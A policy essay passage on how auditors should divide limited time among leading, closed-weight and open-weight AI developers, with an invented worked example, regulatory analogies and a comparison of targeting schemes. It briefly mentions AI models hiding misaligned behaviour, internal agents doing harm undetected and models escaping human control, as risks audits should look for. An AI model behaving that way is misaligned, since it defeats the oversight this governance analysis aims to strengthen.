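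The rule applies to the next block of time, not to the whole budget. Auditors usually find the most obvious faults early, so each further week at the same company tends to be worth less. They can give one block of time to the company with the largest gain, recalculate, and repeat. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), a paper about cheating among parties that train a shared model, applies a classical result to this procedure. The procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible benefit if each extra audit adds less when auditors have already done more. AI audits do not always meet that condition. For example, an audit of a coding product built on a Moonshot model is worth more if someone has also audited Moonshot, so auditors should consider the two together.

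### A worked example

Suppose auditors have 20 weeks and can choose among a leader, a closed-weight follower and an open-weight follower. A basic audit takes ten weeks, and a deeper one takes ten more. A disaster at the leader would be twice as bad as one at a follower because its models can do more. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Use of ten weeks | Chance of serious harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Share prevented | Harm prevented |
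|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, basic audit | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Leader, deeper audit | – | – | – | Another 10% | 4 |
| Closed follower, basic audit | 6% | 500 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Closed follower, deeper audit | – | – | – | Another 8% | 2.4 |
| Open follower, basic audit | 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Open follower, deeper audit | – | – | – | Another 4% | 2 |

The best plan is a basic audit of the closed follower and another of the leader, which together would prevent 17 units of harm. Spending all 20 weeks on the leader would prevent 12. The open follower has the largest expected harm but is the third priority, because an audit there would reduce harm the least.

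A different assumption about the open follower reverses this. If it showed auditors the model before release and fixed what they found, the audit might prevent 25% of the expected harm instead of 10%, or 12.5 units, which is more than any other option. The open follower displaces the leader once the audit prevents more than 16% of that harm.

The closed follower's rank depends on how many of the attackers stopped by its new safeguards switch to another model. Some will switch if an equally capable open model is already available. If switching halved the share prevented, from 30% to 15%, auditing the closed follower would prevent 4.5 units, slightly less than auditing the open follower.

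The best split also depends on the size of the worst disaster. If a disaster at the leader would do more than 2,250 units of harm, or four and a half times as much as one at a follower, auditors should spend all 20 weeks at the leader. Auditing only the leaders therefore makes sense for someone who thinks that losing control of a frontier system is by far the greatest danger, but not for someone more worried about cyberattacks, which a six-month-old model can also carry out.

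An audit that prevents little harm can still be worthwhile if it is quick. Testing the open follower's model after release might take two weeks and prevent only 3% of the expected harm, by warning defenders. That is 1.5 units of harm prevented, or 0.75 per week, close to the 0.8 per week for the basic audit of the leader.

Auditors know less about the share prevented than about the other three quantities. Black and Baldwin point out that a regulator can estimate the return on an inspection if it has seen many similar cases, but not if the harm is rare or the regulator seldom deals with the firm. Both problems apply to AI, so the rule is more useful for finding the assumption on which a decision depends than for calculating an exact answer. Auditors could improve their estimates by recording which faults each company fixed after an audit and having outside testers check the fixes.

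### What an audit can change

Leading developers can act on an auditor's findings while a model is still private. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers have fixed safety problems that British and American government testers found before release. A company that expects an independent review may also invest in safeguards earlier.

Some of the leading developers' most serious risks are not visible from outside. METR proposes to examine whether a developer's training hides evidence of misaligned behaviour, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up its progress. Auditors cannot answer these questions by testing a released model. But Anthropic and OpenAI already have better safeguards than most, so a short audit of their public products may find few easy improvements.

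Closed followers such as SpaceXAI can make more easy improvements, because other companies already use defences against the weaknesses that testers have found. A new filter also protects against every user at once, even if the model has been on sale for months. But the company can loosen the filter just as quickly after the auditors leave.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine governance once or twice a year, review big releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for anything that can change from day to day. A project called stampr-AI already checks APIs for signs that a company has changed its model. With tools like this, auditors could leave a trailing developer with closed models after a few weeks and return when something important changes.

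An audit of an open-weight model can prevent harm from that model only if it happens before the developer publishes the weights. Developers sometimes delay publication briefly. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing the weights, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A basic audit usually takes longer than that, so auditors would have to start earlier or check only the most dangerous abilities.

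OpenAI set a useful precedent with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Brundage and colleagues report that outside experts saw drafts of the company's risk assessment and recommended changes. The assessment focused on training the model further to make it more dangerous, which is the right test for a model whose weights will be public.

After a model is released, auditors can still influence the developer's next one. Outside testers can examine the released model without anyone's permission and tell software makers what attackers can now do. They can also tell cloud companies which open models to monitor most closely.

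### When a company refuses or is in another country

Auditors who need a company's consent cannot audit it if it refuses. If they simply followed the rule, they would set *s* at nearly zero for that company and go elsewhere, so any company could avoid an audit by refusing.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that ratings that assume the worst give companies a reason to be more open, but outsiders can no longer treat the ratings as the assessor's best guess, and a company's staff may dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, which graded AI companies, at first marked Google down on security because it disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the grades less credible. But if assessors publish only their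 best guess, a company with unusually poor practices benefits from hiding them.

Black and Baldwin suggest scoring a firm's risk separately from its willingness to change. If resistance raised the risk score, inspectors would be sent to the firms where they achieve least, and if it lowered the score, firms would be rewarded for resisting. AI auditors could similarly publish their best estimate of the danger alongside a list of what the company refused to show them. Government buyers and insurers could then penalise the company for refusing, which auditors have no power to do.

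Chinese developers are harder to audit, even if they are willing, because Chinese and US laws restrict what a foreign auditor can see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency inspect only the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. The paper acknowledges that on-site inspection is contentious and that Soviet objections to it held up arms control during the Cold War. Such an agreement is unlikely to help with models released in 2027.

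For Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, outside testing is the best option available now, and a Chinese auditor using shared standards could add some inside knowledge. A foreign company that keeps its weights private is harder to test, because testers have to use the company's own service, where it can see their questions and change the model while they work.

### Testers and analysts

Auditors can't all do each other's work. Shlegeris separates fact generation, such as attacking a model to see whether its safeguards hold, from evidence analysis, or judging what all the available facts imply about risk. He thinks these tasks probably need very different skills, and that one organisation need not do both. People who test a company's network security by breaking into it gain little from working beside those who write the overall assessment.

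Shlegeris criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for failing to distinguish between the two jobs. The proposal partly allows for the difference, because a lead auditor would hire specialists for particular tests and take responsibility for the conclusions. But its estimate of a few hundred specialists does not show how many can do each job.

Shlegeris classifies CAISI's test of DeepSeek as generating facts, METR's review of Anthropic's risk report as analysing evidence, and METR's report on four companies as doing both. He expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the most important evidence and companies to report the rest. That is realistic for Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports that need expert readers, but much less so for DeepSeek, which discloses very little about its safety testing.

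Testers and analysts should therefore be divided differently among developers. Testers can learn a great deal from an open-weight model, but analysts can add little without internal documents. Analysts are most valuable at the leading developers. A trailing developer with a closed model and weak safeguards needs testers to find the flaws in those safeguards, then analysts to work out why the company did not fix them.

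*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a narrower job for analysts, checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, and describes minimal to comprehensive versions of this review. Such a review cannot show whether the framework itself is good. It could work at Meta, which has a detailed framework, but not at Mistral or DeepSeek, which had no framework of their own for reviewers to grade this year.

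Analysts must also decide whether to judge a company's present risks or its preparation for future ones. Shlegeris notes that present risks may look unimportant until shortly before they become severe, while judging preparation requires contentious assumptions about the future. Those assumptions are less of a problem at a trailing developer, because its next models will probably have abilities that the leading developers' models already have. Auditors can therefore ask how it plans to handle dangers that people have already seen.

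### What other inspectors have learned

Regulators in other fields have long had too few inspectors, and one popular answer is to concentrate on firms that have broken the rules before. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes Winston Harrington's 1988 model of this approach. A regulator sorts firms into two groups and inspects one of them, the target group, more often and fines it more heavily. A firm that fails an inspection joins the target group, and a targeted firm can leave by passing one. Targeted firms therefore comply both to avoid a fine and to escape the extra scrutiny.

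Friesen's formulas show how strong the wish to escape can be. Suppose that inspectors visit half of the targeted firms and a tenth of the others each year, that only targeted firms pay fines, and that the fine is $1 million. Suppose also that firms value a cost next year at 90% of the same cost today. A targeted firm that breaks the rules expects to pay $500,000 a year in fines, but it would spend up to

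$500,000 × (1 + (0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1)) ≈ $1.7 million

a year on compliance in order to leave the group.

But by leaving the target group, the firm gains the freedom to break the rules again. In this example, it complies only while it is in the group, about one year in six. Friesen shows that targeting has no advantage over ordinary inspection if the regulator wants full compliance. Targeting is therefore a poor way to prevent biological catastrophe, which a single lapse could cause, but it could work for routine duties such as reporting incidents on time.

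Friesen also found a cheaper version, in which firms enter the target group at random and leave only by passing an inspection. This version fails if compliance is expensive or the regulator wants nearly all firms to comply.

The evidence for Harrington's model is mixed. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the model's results may not hold if firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs, as is certainly the case with AI developers. In a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan (2006), people responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but less sharply than the model implies. The model also assumes a regulator that can enter and fine any firm, which voluntary AI auditors cannot do.

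Past behaviour can still help inspectors choose where to look. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* compared the records of two American regulators. When safety inspectors visited, sites that broke environmental rules most or all of the time had workplace conditions more than five times as severe, on average, as other sites. A poor security record or a history of missed safety commitments might similarly point to wider problems at an AI company, though nobody has yet tested this.

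### Companies that look less risky

*When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) also examines how environmental regulators deal with the many sites they consider low-risk, a label that in practice means low priority. Black and Baldwin distinguish sites that could not do much harm from those that are safe only because they are well managed, and ask whether the risk could change or add up before the next review. For example, waste from one dairy farm barely affects a river, but waste from thousands of farms can pollute it.

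An annual review could miss a large change in a trailing AI developer's capabilities. Moonshot's models, for example, went from a modest gain on cyber tests to completing a simulated network attack in eight months. Auditors need to check a low-priority developer at least every time it releases a much stronger model, even if the check is brief.

Other organisations can do some of that work. The environmental regulator for England and Wales cut its visits to certain pig and poultry farms from two a year to one every three years. Companies that already inspected the farms for supermarkets visited annually and sent the regulator their results. Similarly, ordinary security firms could check how trailing developers protect their networks and leave the AI-specific work to the few people who can do it.

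A brief check is worthwhile only if it can find something. Training slides from NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, compare taking two samples from every low-risk shipment with taking 20 samples from one shipment in ten. If one item in 10,000 is infested, a two-sample inspection finds a pest about once in 5,000 visits and a 20-sample inspection about once in 500. Both approaches find the same number of pests overall, but the second needs only a tenth of the visits.

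Auditing an AI company from the inside takes contracts, secure computers and legal advice, so a few thorough audits are better than a superficial audit of every company. It makes sense to test every model that the public can download, because those tests require none of this.

### Banks and nuclear plants

British bank supervisors used risk scores before the 2008 financial crisis, and Black and Baldwin say this approach is widely thought to have failed badly. The supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to dangers that ran through the whole financial system. AI developers also share weaknesses. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and many products can depend on one open-weight model. Auditors could look for such problems with themed inspections, which examine a single issue at many companies. But when Britain's workplace safety regulator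 tried this, inspectors felt unable to act on dangers they noticed outside the chosen topic.

Regulators station staff inside American nuclear plants and the most important banks. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing the same at AI companies, and METR's staff at Anthropic are an early version of this. Stationing staff suits a company whose systems change every week, but it takes too many people to do at every company.

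International nuclear safeguards combine cheap remote monitoring with a limited number of visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists their main parts as records of nuclear material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. The same combination would work for AI, but most of the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on would have no equivalent. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a data centre contains no physical trace of whether a computation was allowed. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone can download one and measure what it does.

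Nuclear inspectors also depend on consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that countries accept safeguards in return for civilian nuclear technology, and that the agreement giving inspectors wider access is voluntary. AI auditors have less to offer. The closest equivalent is probably access to government contracts or large markets, which matters little to a company that gives its model away.

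### Comparing the options

**Auditing only the leaders** makes sense if the worst dangers appear there first. It also keeps scarce experts together at companies that can act on their findings before release. Its main weakness is that more dangerous models go unaudited as followers reach the same abilities.

**Distance from the frontier** determines the depth of an audit in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which assigns AAL-2 to the nearest companies and AAL-1 to others within a year of the frontier. This gives the newest abilities the closest attention without ignoring trailing companies, and it makes the order of priority clear. But the scheme never reaches a company that stays just outside the one-year limit, and it doesn't account for how much an audit can change. For example, if the scheme covered open weights, Moonshot would get an AAL-2 audit even if the auditors arrived after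 it had published them.

**A fixed danger threshold**, such as the ability to build working exploits, is tied more directly to harm, but some dangers are hard to measure. Good tests exist for cyberattacks, but there is no agreed test for whether a model could help a novice make a virus or would escape human control. A fixed number of auditors would also have less time for each company as more companies crossed the threshold.

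**Screening everyone** and reserving deep audits for the developers flagged can save a lot of time if the screen is good. Suppose that three of ten developers have a serious fault, a deep audit takes ten weeks, a screen takes one, and the budget is 40 weeks. Four deep audits of developers chosen at random would find 1.2 of the faults on average. Screening all ten leaves time for three deep audits. If the screen flags two faulty developers and two sound ones, auditing three of those four will find 1.5 faults on average. If it flags only one faulty developer and two sound ones, the audits will find one fault, fewer than the average from choosing at random without screening.

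An outside screen is likely to miss faults inside a company. For open-weight models, a warning from the screen also comes too late for the model that triggered it. Auditors would have to use the warning to seek access to the next model, which may be only months away.

**Random audits** can find problems that nobody thought to screen for, and companies cannot predict when they will be audited. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) recommends keeping a random element even when regulators could use data to choose every visit, and prefers simple rules that regulators can explain. But random choice works less well with a dozen developers than with thousands of factories. One random audit a year would give each of the 12 main AI developers about an 8% chance of being selected, and developers that refused audits would not be audited at all.

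Thinly spread checks may not deter anyone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models companies that can gain by misreporting their category. In the model, if the audit budget falls below a minimum, all the companies claim to be in the most favourable category, and the best use of the budget is to check only those claims. A small team of AI auditors might likewise do best to check the boldest safety claims, such as a company's statement that its model cannot help with a biological attack. Random selection is more useful inside a company that has already agreed to an audit, for choosing which logs, systems or past releases the auditors examine.

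The table applies the five schemes to seven developers as they stood in early December 2026. It assumes that each scheme covers open-weight developers and that they cooperate.

| Scheme | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Moonshot | Z.ai | SpaceXAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | Audit | None | None | None | None |
| Distance from the frontier | AAL-2 | AAL-2 | AAL-1 | AAL-1 | Perhaps none |
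| Danger threshold for cyberattacks | Audit | Audit | Audit | Unclear without tests | Unclear without tests |
| Screening, then deep audits | Probably a deep audit | Deep audit of the next model | Deep audit of the next model | Deep audit, because of weak safeguards | Depends on the screen |
| One random audit a year | 8% chance each | 8% chance | 8% chance | 8% chance | 8% chance |

A mixture of schemes would work better than any single one, because the leaders' most important risks may be internal, while anyone can test the open-weight developers' models. American workplace safety inspectors already use a mixture. According to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* (2025), their list includes sites with high injury rates, sites with rising rates, a random sample of sites that failed to report, and some sites with low rates, to check that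 the figures are accurate.

The leading AI developers should have standing AAL-2 audits. Testers should check each new flagship model from the other developers for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and a bad result should lead to a full audit. SpaceXAI would be near the front of the queue because its safeguards are weak and it can still fix them. Auditors should also keep perhaps a tenth of their time for random checks and for companies that disclose almost nothing. If Moonshot or Z.ai offered real access before its next release, early enough to act on the findings, that audit should take priority over a deeper audit of a leading developer.
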